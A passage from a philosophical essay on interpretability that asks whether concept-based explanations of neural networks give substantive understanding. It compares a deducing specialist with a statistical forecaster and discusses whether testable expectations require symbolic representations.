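Suppose there is such a feature, X. Knowing its effects would support predictions such as "if X is above some level, the model will do a certain thing", which is the kind that still held when "stripes" became "dax". If the effects held without exception, these predictions could even be deductions. But a person couldn't tell from reading a new text whether it will trigger X. A list of known triggers wouldn't help with a text that isn't on it, unless the person knew what the triggers have in common. They would have to run the model up to that layer and measure X. A human concept is therefore unnecessary for predicting what follows from an internal state, but very useful for predicting the state from the input.

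### Two observers

Two hypothetical people study the same language model while it answers 10,000 requests. One, a specialist, has a proven rule for 200 of the requests, all of which ask for the largest of several numbers. She correctly deduces the model's answers to all 200 and makes no prediction about the rest. The other, a forecaster, predicts all 10,000 answers and gets 9,000 right, but she can't explain how she does it or tell which predictions will be wrong.

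| View | The specialist | The forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Premise 1 | Meets the requirement for 200 requests | Fails it |
| Boge and Mosig | Has a testable explanation | Has testable predictions but no explanation to test |
| Páez | Understands a small part of the model | Understands much more, if she can also tell what would change an answer and make use of it |
| Beisbart | Understands why the model gives those answers, if the proof leaves out what is irrelevant | Has at most objectual understanding |
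| Freeborn | Understands the model's behaviour on those requests | Understands it tacitly, unless she has only memorised examples |

Queloz's ideal applies to the model and so doesn't rank the observers.

According to Freeborn, a further test could settle whether the forecaster understands the model. We could reword the requests in ways that shouldn't affect the model's answers. If her predictions stay accurate, she is probably using some compact model of its behaviour, whether or not she can describe it. If they become inaccurate, she was relying on resemblances to requests she had seen.

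The forecaster's main weakness is that she doesn't know which requests she can predict reliably. Boge and Mosig describe a similar situation in medicine. The British navy gave its sailors lemons against scurvy from 1797, but for more than a century the remedy sometimes failed and nobody knew why. Boiling the juice, storing it in copper and replacing the lemons with West Indian limes had all weakened the remedy. The discovery of vitamin C explained the failures. Likewise, if someone chose requests only from the 1,000 that the forecaster gets wrong, her success rate would fall from 90% to zero, while the specialist's deductions would still hold. But the forecaster is far more useful for requests chosen at random.

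Deduction therefore protects against badly chosen cases, which is a good reason to want it, but that doesn't make it a condition of understanding. A third observer who made the forecaster's 9,000 correct predictions, and could also name the features of a request that mattered, would understand the model better than the forecaster without deducing any answers. Premise 1 is therefore too strong as it stands. A defender could reserve the term "substantive understanding" for the specialist, but the argument's conclusion is that concept-based explanations only redescribe, and the third observer's explanation does more than that.

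### Whether testable expectations need symbols

The argument for Premise 1 supports a weaker version, that an explanation gives substantive understanding only if it leads to testable expectations about cases that weren't used to build it. To reach the original conclusion from this version, we would also have to change Premise 2 to the claim that a concept-based explanation can lead to such expectations only if the network realises the concepts as symbols.

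That claim is false. Dalal and colleagues expected from the label "crosswalk" that there would be more activity for new pictures of crosswalks than for other pictures. Hornischer and Leitgeb expected from the strengths in their account that their interventions would reverse a model's verdicts on film reviews. Both expectations could have been wrong but were borne out, and neither depended on the network processing an arrangement of reusable parts.

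Symbols matter more when the new case is a new arrangement of familiar parts. If a network has an unrelated vector for every arrangement, like the one McCoy and colleagues built from random vectors, nothing carries over from old arrangements to new ones. An explanation based on the old ones then gives us no expectations about the new ones, so it doesn't meet even the weaker requirement.

However, something can carry over to new cases without being a symbol. Suppose a network's vector for "clever" changes somewhat when the word moves from the subject to the object, so that an edit based on the first vector works 80% of the time in the new position. The vector can't be reused exactly, and a long deduction that depended on it would soon become unreliable. But anyone who knew the rate could expect about 80 of the next hundred edits to succeed, and would have reason to revise the explanation if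 only 40 did.
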